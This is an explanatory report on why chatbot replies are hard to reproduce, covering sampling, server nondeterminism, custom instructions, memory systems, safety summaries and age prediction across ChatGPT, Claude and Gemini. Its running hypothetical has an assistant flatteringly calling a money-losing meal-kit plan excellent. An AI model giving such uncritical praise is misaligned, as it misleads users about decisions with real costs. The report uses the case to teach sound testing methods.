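# How memory, custom instructions and personalization affect the reproduction of chatbot behavior

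## What it takes to reproduce a chatbot's reply

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation with its user. The best-known consumer chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. These products also adapt to each user. A user can write custom instructions that apply to every later chat, and the product can keep notes about the user and draw on old conversations. Personal context is everything a product adds to the model's input because of who the user is.

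Users, journalists and researchers post conversations in which a chatbot did something odd or harmful, and other people try to reproduce the behavior. Personalization complicates this because even people who type exactly the same words may be using a differently personalized system. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, found that identical questions can get markedly different answers from one user's account, another user's account, and a model with no user information.

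In a hypothetical case, a user posts a conversation in which she describes a plan to sell meal kits for $10 each. Each kit costs her $14 to make and deliver, and she expects growth to cover the loss. The assistant calls the plan excellent. Readers will want to know whether the assistant would give the same reply again, whether the reply broke the developer's published rules, and whether it reflects the model's own tendency or something in her account.

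### The model keeps nothing between calls

A chatbot's model is distinct from the product the developer has built around it. The model is a large set of fixed numbers, called parameters, and the computation that uses them to turn input text into output text. The product includes the app, the developer's instructions, stored memories, web search and other tools. A chat does not change the parameters, so the model itself does not retain what a user told it yesterday.

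Outside software sends requests to a model through a programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its interface as stateless by default, so the software has to send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer ways to store the conversation on their servers, but this only changes where the history is kept. When a developer chains responses together on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input for each new response.

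If a chatbot appears to remember something from last month, the product has put that information into the model's input. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison reports that by the spring of 2025, ChatGPT's input included a summary of the user's past conversations.

Statelessness helps anyone checking a report. Anthropic notes that the caller can write the earlier assistant messages in a request, so they do not have to come from Claude. A tester can therefore paste in the posted conversation up to the disputed reply and generate that reply repeatedly, without steering a new conversation to the same point. For the same reason, reports call for some caution, because a genuine reply can follow a history that somebody made up.

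The pasted text also doesn't always include the whole original input, which can contain reasoning and tool calls from earlier turns that a screenshot doesn't capture. Anthropic tells developers to send earlier responses back unchanged because they can contain both. OpenAI returns reasoning in encrypted form, and some of its models can use reasoning from earlier turns in the next one.

### Six inputs to a reply

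It helps to treat a reply as a random draw from a probability distribution:

P(reply | model version, developer and operator instructions, personal context at that moment, conversation, tools, sampling settings)

The vertical bar means "given". If any item to its right changes, the probabilities of the possible replies may change too. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes AI agents in much the same way, treating the output as a sample that depends on the user's goal, the conversation history, memory, the available tools and the state of the outside world.

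The **model version** is the particular set of parameters that produced the reply. Outsiders often know the model name shown in the menu but seldom know the exact version. OpenAI's API lists dated identifiers such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 alongside undated ones such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, but a person who posts a chat can rarely supply a date.

**Developer and operator instructions.** The model's developer, or a business that deploys the model (the operator), writes instructions that precede or accompany the conversation. Outsiders normally do not see these instructions, which can also change during a chat. On many Claude models, Anthropic's interface accepts a new system instruction partway through, with the same authority as the one at the top.

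Reproducing a chatbot's reply requires the user's personal context as it was when the chatbot replied. Memories accumulate, so the context behind a reply in March may no longer exist in June. An outsider normally knows nothing about this context, and the user may know only part of it.

The **conversation** is the one input that a post usually shows, but the post may start partway through it or leave out an attached file.

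When a chatbot uses a tool, such as a web search or a connected calendar, the results are added to the model's input. A reader may see that a search took place but usually can't see the text it returned, and the same search may return something different tomorrow.

**Sampling settings** control how much chance enters the choice of each token. Chat apps do not normally display them. Newer models have a related setting for reasoning effort, which OpenAI describes as guiding how much the model should think. Its possible values range from "none" to "max", depending on the model.

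A stranger who pastes the meal-kit plan into his own account has therefore matched the conversation and perhaps the model version, but he has guessed at the other four inputs. On memory, Hydari and Iqbal point out that the second call does not repeat the first under the same conditions if the stored material or the way the prompt is assembled has changed, however similar the two look on screen.

### Variation without any personalization

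Suppose that a tester could match all six inputs. The replies would still differ from run to run, mainly because of sampling. At each step the model assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature. The lower it is, the more probability goes to the highest-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. The leading token's probability rises to 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45 percent at 2. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the input, and the model scores the candidates for the next position.

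Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference can change the rest of the reply. An answer to the meal-kit plan that happens to open with "Excellent" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "Before you launch".

The random draw behind a chatbot's reply is repeatable in principle. An algorithm generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same input, seed and numerical conditions must produce the same text. A chat app's user controls only part of the input.

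Many testers can no longer set the temperature to zero, which should make replies easier to reproduce because the software then always takes the most probable token. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting and two related ones. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings either, according to a user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

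Where a temperature setting is available, developers do not promise identical output even at zero. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference entry for the setting, says that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic", and Google Cloud says that a small amount of variation is still possible.

Horace He explained the main reason in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes many people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The number of other people using the service can therefore shift one user's token scores very slightly,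 and when two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one scores higher.

Horace He's team measured how much replies vary on Qwen3-235B, a model with openly available parameters. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

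The experiment used one prompt and one model, and the first divergence is harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. It doesn't show how often a verdict such as "excellent" would flip. In a chat app with sampling switched on, random draws probably account for far more of the variation than rounding does. Still, the experiment shows that temperature zero doesn't reveal one answer that a model "really" gives.

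Engineers can remove this source of variation by using computing routines that give the same result at any batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. The routines are slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), such programs have begun to adopt the fix. It is not yet safe to assume that a given service uses it. As late as November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still described temperature-zero variation in both commercial services and offline use, and a chat user ordinarily cannot find out how the servers are set up.

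Companies can also change a model or the system around it without notice. Cohere, which sells access to its own language models, warns customers that "under-the-hood updates" may stop a seed from giving the same output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI has exposed a "system fingerprint" in its API to help developers track such changes. A screenshot of a chat does not include this fingerprint. These examples show that unannounced changes are possible, but not how often they happen in consumer products or how large they are.

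Retirements are easier to follow because developers announce them. OpenAI set August 10, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, where requests to retired models fail. Partner companies set their own retirement dates. A report about a retired model may be accurate but no longer testable.

### Comparing rates

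Since the same inputs can yield different replies, a single rerun is weak evidence of whether a chatbot gave a reported reply. If one of the eight "New York City" answers had been the controversial one, one more run would have had less than a 1 percent chance of producing that wording, even with the same prompt, the same model and the temperature at zero.

Reproducing a reported behavior means running the same input repeatedly under the same conditions and measuring how often the behavior recurs. Hydari and Iqbal similarly recommend looking at the spread of outcomes over many runs when testing AI agents whose behavior is expected to vary.

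To measure how often a chatbot gives a certain reply, a tester needs a rule for which replies count. Hydari and Iqbal separate differences in wording from differences that matter for the task, and a tester of the meal-kit report has to do the same. The tester could count every reply that endorses the plan without mentioning the $4 loss on each kit, whether or not it uses the word "excellent", and then compare conditions. In an invented example, 20 runs in the user's own account produce 15 endorsements, while 20 runs in a clean session, with personal context switched off as far as the product allows, produce 4. A gap that large would provide information that no pair of screenshots could.

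Whether a reply broke the rules depends on the developer's specification, not on how often the reply appears. A specification is a published document on how the developer's models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A reply that appears in only one of 500 runs can still violate the specification.

If the praise is the model's own tendency, it reflects a disposition, which is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across a stated range of inputs. To test for this, the tester holds the model version fixed, varies the conversation and the personal context, and checks whether the praise persists. The claim has to include the range, because "this model overpraises business plans" and "this model overpraises business plans when the user has asked for encouragement" need different tests.

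The main obstacle is confounds, which are conditions that vary together with the suspected cause, so that their effects can be mistaken for its effects. Willison ran into one when he gave ChatGPT an ambiguous photograph of his neighborhood to see whether the model could work out the location. He then realized that his earlier chats had already revealed that he lived in Half Moon Bay, California, and he had to restart the experiment. A correct guess could have come from the picture or from his stored history, and the answer alone would not have shown which. The meal-kit user has the same problem if, say, she once asked her assistant to be encouraging or has spent weeks telling it how much the business means to her.

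## How personal context is collected and reaches the model

The woman with the meal-kit plan could probably tell a tester what her custom instructions say, but she would have more trouble describing the rest of her personal context. It includes notes the product wrote about her in the background, an estimate of her age, and possibly information from her email. Each part changes on its own schedule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also rebuilt the systems that handle this context since 2024, so many descriptions from 2025 no longer match the products.

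### Custom instructions and tone settings

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, users on the Free and Go plans can store up to 1,500 characters of custom instructions, and users on other plans can store up to 5,000, or roughly 800 words. OpenAI has no API for custom instructions, but it tells developers to use a system message, an instruction that precedes the conversation, for a similar effect. A tester with the user's exact wording can therefore come close to recreating this part of the user's context, although the app may add its own wording around it.

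Custom instructions are the most stable part of personal context because they change only when the user edits them. An edit can still complicate a test. OpenAI says that changes take effect immediately in all chats, including existing ones. If the meal-kit user added "be blunt with me" in May and then asked for a new reply in her March chat, that reply would follow the May instruction, even though the earlier messages date from March. But OpenAI also says on the same page that updates affect only future conversations, so a careful tester would start a new chat rather than rely on either statement.

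ChatGPT also has tone settings, which OpenAI introduced in December 2025, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Users can turn each one up or down, and the settings work alongside custom instructions, saved memories and a chosen "personality". In OpenAI's example, a request for job interview tips gets a reply that begins "Nice" when enthusiasm is turned up, while turning it down should make the reply calmer and "more objective" but just as long and complete.

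An excited answer to the meal-kit plan could therefore come partly from a setting the user chose months earlier and forgot. OpenAI gives sample replies for these settings but not the instruction the model receives, so a tester can't copy a tone setting into an API request the way he can copy custom instructions.

### Saved memories

ChatGPT's first memory feature saved information as ordinary text. In *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*, Willison describes the instruction he got ChatGPT to print in February 2024, which gave the model a tool called "bio". To save a piece of information, the model sent a message to this tool, and the product stored the message as a note. In later chats, the product added the stored notes to the model's input under the label "model set context".

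OpenAI dates the launch of saved memories to April 2024 in *ChatGPT メモリ機能のより強固な基盤*, the Japanese version of its 2026 announcement of a new memory system. OpenAI says ChatGPT wrote these memories only during a chat and depended on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The memories also went out of date because nothing revised them after events such as the trip had passed.

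According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A user may then have a saved memory about herself but no way to check what she originally said.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT saved about 80 users. An earlier project had recruited these users through Prolific, a site that connects researchers with paid participants. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants requested their ChatGPT records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them. The researchers searched the records for the bio tool's confirmations that it had updated the notes, then traced each confirmation to the note and the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 memory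 entries from 65 of the 80 participants.

By the paper's count, ChatGPT created 96 percent of the memory entries without a request from the user. The count comes from a search of users' messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and only 84 entries followed a message that contained one. The search may have missed requests in other words, possibly in other languages, since the listed terms are English and 60 percent of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if it missed three requests for every one it found, more than 80 percent of the entries would still be unrequested.

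Dash and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the content of the entries. About 52 percent included psychological information, meaning a statement about the user's emotions, desires, intentions, beliefs or other mental states. Two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 93 percent of the time on average.

"Psychological" covers a wide range here. Desires appeared in 73 percent of these entries, and the category includes everyday preferences and goals. One of the paper's more intimate examples is a note that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. An entry such as "wants to leave her job and run a food business" would also count, and could easily affect a reply about meal kits.

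The researchers found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28 percent of the entries. A separate label for the law's specially protected categories, such as health and religion, applied to 7 percent. These figures are less certain because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on the legal categories only 74 percent of the time.

The paper also reports that 84 percent of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. The researchers based this figure on how much of each memory's wording also appeared in the user's history. That history included ChatGPT's own earlier memories, so some of the overlap is between one memory and another. The overlap was 63 percent when they compared the memories only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and 47 percent when they used only the message that triggered the memory.

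A second test in the same study is more informative about accuracy. GPT-4o graded how well the full history supported each entry. It judged that 77 percent of the entries stated or paraphrased something in the history, 14 percent were logical inferences, and 9 percent had weak or no support. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." Some entries that seemed unsupported may have come from uploaded files, which the researchers did not give to the grader.

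Most notes in the study were reasonably faithful, but an account with dozens of them could easily contain a few that the user would dispute. The study covers only notes written with the bio tool, and its donated records predate the memory system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026, so its percentages do not apply to chat-history memory or the newer system.

### Chat-history memory

On April 10, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats. Paying users got the feature first, and free users began to get it that June. Johann Rehberger's investigation suggested that ChatGPT often updated a summary of the user's conversations and inserted it at the start of every new chat. This design is simpler than the one Willison initially assumed, in which ChatGPT searched old chats for passages relevant to the new question.

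Willison used a prompt circulating online to make ChatGPT print its summary of him. The summary had four parts: how he liked the assistant to respond, topics of past conversations, facts about him, and data about his use of the product. The facts included his home town and his fondness for pelicans. The usage data included his approximate location, device, local hour, account age, average message length and the share of his chats that had used each model. One line listed 25 percent of his recent messages as "good interaction quality" and 7 percent as bad.

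Some of this data changed even if the user did nothing. Willison's summary gave his local hour as 6, so the input for a chat that afternoon would have been different. Two chats from the same account could therefore have different inputs even if the user typed the same words on the same day, though one changed number probably has a tiny effect on the reply in most cases.

ChatGPT also inserted a list of recent conversations. Willison cites notes by Shlok Khemani, who studied the system from the outside and found that the list contained dates, topics and selected messages from the user but none of the assistant's replies. The missing replies could matter for a report of excessive praise. If the meal-kit user had spent weeks describing her hopes for the business, the list could bring her hopeful messages into a new chat without any warnings ChatGPT had given her.

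These accounts are based on text that ChatGPT printed when people asked for it. They may be incomplete, and they describe the product as it was in 2025.

This kind of memory can alter an answer without any request from the user. Willison uploaded a photograph of his dog, Cleo, sitting on gravel and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but it also added a large blue sign that read "Half Moon Bay", the name of his home town, which he had not mentioned in the prompt. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT answered that it suited the setting of the photograph and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

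A chatbot's explanation of its own output can be wrong about the cause, but this one fits the other evidence, since Willison's summary listed Half Moon Bay as his location. Someone else who uploaded the same photograph with the same prompt would have been unlikely to get that sign. If Willison had reported the sign as a quirk of the image generator, other people's failure to reproduce it would have looked like evidence against him.

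### Dreaming and the system of June 2026

OpenAI calls the background process that produces these memories "dreaming". It runs outside the chat and combines many conversations into a current picture of the user, so the user doesn't have to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. OpenAI describes three stages of ChatGPT's memory: saved memories alone in 2024, saved memories with the first version of dreaming in 2025, and a new version of dreaming in 2026 that can work without the saved list.

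The new version reached Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States first. Other countries and the cheaper plans were to follow over several weeks. OpenAI says it cut the computation needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its previous level. During the rollout, two people who both had memory switched on could have been using different systems.

Dreaming also rewrites facts that have gone out of date. OpenAI's example is a memory that the user will travel to Singapore in July. After the trip, the system changes it to record that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. The accompanying demonstration compares two replies to a user who asks for take-out that is still open. One assumes that he is still in Singapore and recommends places open at 5:19 on a Sunday morning. The other recommends restaurants near his home in California.

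The two replies in the demonstration differ in model version as well as memory, since OpenAI labels the first as GPT-5.2 Instant and the second as GPT-5.3 Instant. A model probably couldn't have guessed the user's home town without stored information, so the example still shows what memory can do. But it can't show how much of the difference in tone or detail comes from memory.

Automatically rewriting memories is useful in everyday use, but it makes a past reply harder to reproduce. If ChatGPT had stored in March that the meal-kit user planned to launch her business in June, it might update that memory in July to state that she had launched. Asked again about the plan, the model might then treat the business as already running. The updated memory could also be false if she had postponed the launch without mentioning it. OpenAI does not explain how the system distinguishes a completed plan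 from an abandoned one.

Users can view a summary of these memories. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the summary as a page with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI says the page is a high-level view that may leave out details and sources, so it isn't a copy of the text that reaches the model.

The current help page distinguishes "improved memory", which continually updates a broad summary, from "legacy saved memories", which keeps an explicit list. Some users can switch between them, so reporting only that "memory was on" does not identify which system was running.

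OpenAI now also says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context in a user's history when this is likely to improve the answer, rather than for every response. A marketing question and an algebra question asked from the same account may therefore bring different personal information into the input. A small change in a tester's wording could also change what is included. It is unclear from the page whether ChatGPT still inserts a general summary into every new chat, as it did in 2025.

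Memory can also reach the model indirectly. ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a web search query, for example by adding the user's location or diet to a search for restaurants, so personal context can change what a tool returns.

The personal context a model receives also depends on where the chat takes place. ChatGPT lets users group related chats into projects, and since August 2025 a project can have its own memory. With this option on, a chat in the project can draw on the project's other chats but not on memories from outside it. If a user asked about the meal kits inside a "business" project and again in an ordinary chat, the two answers would draw on different chat histories.

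### Files and connected apps

Personal context now includes more than what people type into a chatbot. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can personalize answers with files stored in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI added Box, Dropbox and SharePoint to the Library in September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. In late October, it began letting people stay signed in to two accounts in its phone apps, each with its own chats, memory and settings, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. That same week, OpenAI announced in its *Release notes* that users could connect iCloud Mail and Calendar. *ChatGPT*, OpenAI's index of help articles, also covers connections to Outlook, Slack, Notion, health information and, in the United States, financial accounts.

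These connections let other people change a user's personal context. If a supplier emails the meal-kit user a lower price for ingredients, the message may become available to ChatGPT before she has read it. The same can happen when a colleague edits a shared document. Disconnecting an app stops future access, but OpenAI notes that it does not delete past conversations that used the app's content, so information from an old email can remain in the chat history.

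### Safety summaries and age prediction

Two further inputs depend on the account, although OpenAI does not offer them as personalization. The first is the safety summary, which the company announced in May 2026 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. Each summary is a short factual note, written by a model trained for safety reasoning, about something in an earlier conversation that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. OpenAI says that it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, but it does not say how long it keeps them. The summaries currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

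The notes exist because a request that looks harmless by itself can be alarming in light of an earlier conversation. ChatGPT might answer an ambiguous question about medication from most people but respond more cautiously to someone who had described suicidal thoughts the week before. A stranger who tried to reproduce the cautious reply would probably fail, and the posted conversation would not show why.

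OpenAI reports that, on GPT-5.5 Instant, its updates improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in harm-to-others cases. These figures come from internal tests on deliberately difficult scenarios, and the announcement does not give the starting rates. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, so they contain some errors. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. The summaries are therefore unlikely to explain praise of a meal-kit plan, but could plausibly explain an unexpected refusal on a sensitive subject. Switching memory off does not disable this use of context.

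The second input is an estimate of the user's age. OpenAI began introducing age prediction on consumer plans in January 2026, according to *Our approach to age prediction*. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals: the general topics a person discusses, how and at what times of day they use ChatGPT, and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave and can change over time, so an adult's account may move into ChatGPT for Teens after months of ordinary use. The user then gets an email and can verify their age with an outside company, after which OpenAI stops running predictions on the account.

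According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teen version of ChatGPT should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence, and it can guide a student who asks for a quick homework answer through the steps instead. Teens or parents can set hours when this guided study mode is on by default, so the same homework question may get a different kind of answer at 5 p.m. and at 9 p.m. OpenAI doesn't say how the user's age category reaches the model. It could be through an added instruction, a separate filter or both.

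Testers can mistake an effect of age prediction for a change in the model. If ChatGPT wrote a romantic scene for an adult in June and refused in September, the model might have changed, or the system might have reclassified the account as a minor's.

### How Claude and Gemini differ

In September 2025, Claude and ChatGPT had nearly opposite designs for using past conversations. Willison confirmed that Claude began each chat without a stored profile and had two tools for looking up old conversations, one that searched by subject and one that fetched recent chats. Each lookup appeared on screen as a tool call. ChatGPT inserted details from earlier conversations automatically, so users could not tell from the chat when this had happened.

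That contrast no longer holds. Anthropic introduced a stored memory for business customers that same month and extended it to all users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. The older version, which a small number of organizations still use, summarizes a user's chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to every new chat outside a project.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary for most users. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude now saves information during the chat, in short files organized by topic. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take this into account in the next conversation. Two Claude chats an hour apart may therefore have different personal context, whereas the old summary usually stayed the same for a day.

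Claude also still has its search tool. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that paying users can ask Claude to search past chats and that these searches appear as tool calls. The method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of text and adds them to the model's input. Readers who see a search know that old chats entered the conversation. The topic files are a separate channel, and Anthropic describes what they let Claude do but not the exact text the model receives.

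By default, Claude's memory does not save information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, and it never saves some details, such as immigration status and criminal history. A chat inside a project uses the project's memory and the user's general memory, but not the memory of other projects. Deleting a Claude conversation does not remove the memories that came from it, which is also true of ChatGPT's saved memories.

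Claude's stored context can come from another company's assistant. Anthropic's *Importing and exporting your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that users can give the other assistant to get a list of everything it has stored about them, which they can then bring to Claude. Any mistakes in the other assistant's notes could be imported too.

Google's Gemini draws on the broadest set of existing personal records. It could already recall past chats when Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which Google says connects it to a user's Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history, and saved activity from Search, Maps and Shopping. To get answers personalized from photos, a user has to turn on face grouping and identify their own face. Android Authority reported at launch that Gemini selects relevant items as needed rather than loading everything into the model.

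Personal Intelligence started as an optional feature for paying subscribers in the United States, as Engadget reported in *Gemini can now pull context the rest of your Google apps*. Google's documentation from March 2026 still limited it to adults who used Gemini in English. One Gemini user might therefore have connected fifteen years of email while another had no access to the feature.

Google warns that Gemini's answers may not reflect a user's deletions or changes in a connected app until days later. Someone who deletes an email and immediately reruns a question may still get an answer that draws on it.

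The three products have become more similar. All of them can carry information from old chats into new ones and select material according to the question. Besides knowing which company made the chatbot, a tester now needs to know which version of memory the account had, what it was connected to and, if possible, which pieces of stored information the product used for a given reply.

### Restoring an earlier state

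Personal context behaves less like a fixed setting than like a running record. If C(t) is a user's personal context at time t, its next state depends on several things:

C(t+1) = U(C(t), new chats, user edits, connected data, date, product version)

U stands for whatever process the company uses to update the record. The user controls her chats and edits, partly controls the connected data, and doesn't control the date or the product version. The dreaming process can rewrite a memory because July has ended. A new email can add information, and a software update can change what the system keeps.

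Even a complete archive of old chats might not be enough to rebuild an earlier state. OpenAI says that if a user turns memory off and then on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. OpenAI does not promise to recreate the old ones. A model writes these memories, so chance can affect their wording just as it affects a reply. The update process may also have changed since the old memories were written. Some ChatGPT plans offer a version history for saved memories, but going back to an earlier version would restore only one part of the context.

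Testing can also alter the record. If the meal-kit user reruns her question 20 times in ordinary chats, those chats join her history, and the memory system may save a memory that she has doubts about the plan or is testing the assistant. The later runs would then have different inputs from the earlier ones. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat avoids this because it can use existing memories without creating new ones. However, it uses the memories as they are on the day of the test, and they may have changed since the original reply.

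Product updates can also change the model and the personalization at almost the same time. On May 5, 2026, OpenAI began to replace ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5.5 Instant and introduced stronger personalization in the same announcement, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). All users were to get the model, but at first only Plus and Pro subscribers on the web got the new personalization. If one of these subscribers compared replies from April and June, the June replies would have come from a new model, with a new way of using stored information and two more months of history. Paying users could keep the older model for three months, which would have removed only the first of these differences.

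## What users and outsiders can see and switch off

To find out what shaped the praise she received, the meal-kit user has to start with the displays and settings in her own account, which show part of her personal context. A stranger with a link to her chat sees almost none of that context.

### The memory summary and Sources

ChatGPT displays personal context in two main places. The memory summary covers the whole account, and Sources is a list that may appear under an individual reply.

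OpenAI says the summary may omit a remembered detail because it is less relevant, because it is unsuitable for the summary, or because it comes from a source that ChatGPT does not display individually. OpenAI does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. One possibility is that users might object to seeing it. Mikhail Parakhin, whom Willison quotes, recalls this problem with a different product, Microsoft's Bing. His team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles because people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

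Sources is more useful for investigating one reply, because it can show which past chat, saved memory, custom instruction, file or email contributed to it. If the list under the meal-kit reply includes a chat where the user asked for encouragement, she has a good reason to repeat the question without that chat. A missing list is much weaker evidence that personalization had no effect, since OpenAI says Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response.

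Projects are harder to inspect. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, users cannot see a list of a project's memories. A project's instructions also override the account's custom instructions. A user who checks only her account settings may therefore see instructions that did not apply to a reply in the project.

### Asking the chatbot what it knows

OpenAI also suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer can be wrong. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users in the United States through Prolific in April and May 2025. The participants asked ChatGPT standard questions from their own accounts and sent back the replies.

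One question put to ChatGPT was whether it knew the user's name, and the researchers could check its answer. ChatGPT said it did not know the names of 97 (39 percent) of the 251 participants who had supplied one. It gave a name for 36 of the other 149, who had not supplied one, and 15 of those names were wrong.

These participants used GPT-4o mini, so the error rates may not apply to current models. Current models can still make such errors, though, because a model generates its answer like any other reply rather than simply printing a stored record. For the same reason, it adds little when the old assistant confirms that its list is complete, as Anthropic's prompt for importing memories requests. A user could still keep the list as a rough record of her context.

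### The cleanest available session

ChatGPT's closest equivalent to a clean session is a temporary chat with personalization switched off. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user opens a new chat, selects "Temporary", and chooses "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. The chat then uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins, and the user cannot change this setting once the conversation has started. Like any temporary chat, it also creates no memories, so a tester can repeat a question without memories of earlier runs affecting the answers.

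Selecting "Temporary" in ChatGPT does not by itself turn off personalization, which is on by default. When OpenAI was first rolling out its Mac app, its *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app* described a "blank slate" with no memories that still followed custom instructions. In August 2026, OpenAI added an option to let temporary chats use saved memories. Its release notes mentioned the Plus, Pro and Business plans, but the technology site Notebookcheck also found the new menu on a free account in Germany. If someone reports that a behavior "also happened in a temporary chat", that chat may have used custom instructions alone, custom instructions and memories, or neither.

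Even in an unpersonalized chat, OpenAI's safety features can draw on earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Account restrictions also override the "Unpersonalized" choice, so an account that OpenAI has moved into ChatGPT for Teens probably keeps the teen version's behavior.

Tone settings are more likely to affect a test for excessive praise. OpenAI's description of the "Unpersonalized" option does not mention the warmth and enthusiasm settings or the chosen personality. The option may switch these off too, but a careful tester would return them to their defaults before testing.

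Temporary chats also make it harder to keep evidence. If the user leaves one without saving it, she cannot reopen it from her history, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If she saves it, it becomes a regular chat that memory can use, even if it began without personalization. To keep saved chats from affecting later tests, she can finish all her runs before saving any, or copy the text elsewhere.

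### What deletion does

A saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, so a user who wants ChatGPT to stop using a piece of information may have to delete both. If the user deletes only the memory, the original chat stays in the history, where ChatGPT may draw on it again.

OpenAI tells users who want to remove remembered information to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it. They also have to remove it from the memory summary, other chats, Library files and connected apps. Deletions can take time to take effect, so a tester who repeats a question immediately after deleting something cannot be sure that the information is gone. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

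Other controls remove less. "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to something but leaves the original source in place. If the meal-kit user chose this option for her worries about money, the chatbot might mention them less often, but the information would still be in her account. On accounts with separate switches, turning off "Reference chat history" leaves saved memories active, while turning off "Reference saved memories" disables both.

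Deleting memories can also destroy the evidence needed to explain a reply. The "Delete and turn off memory" option in the memory summary removes the remembered information shown there. A user alarmed by a strange answer might reasonably choose it, but she could then no longer compare replies with and without that information. An unpersonalized temporary chat lets her make the comparison and leaves the memories intact.

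### Shared links

Users can publish a ChatGPT conversation through a shared link. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. The link can include images and uploaded files. It opens on OpenAI's site, so it is harder to fake than a screenshot.

But a shared link leaves out Sources and custom instructions. If the meal-kit user had written "always encourage me" in her custom instructions, a reader would see the praise without the instruction. The link would be good evidence that ChatGPT produced the reply, but would not show whether the user had asked for praise. Sharing one chat from a private project also leaves out the project's instructions, files and other chats. A link can even contain just one response from a conversation.

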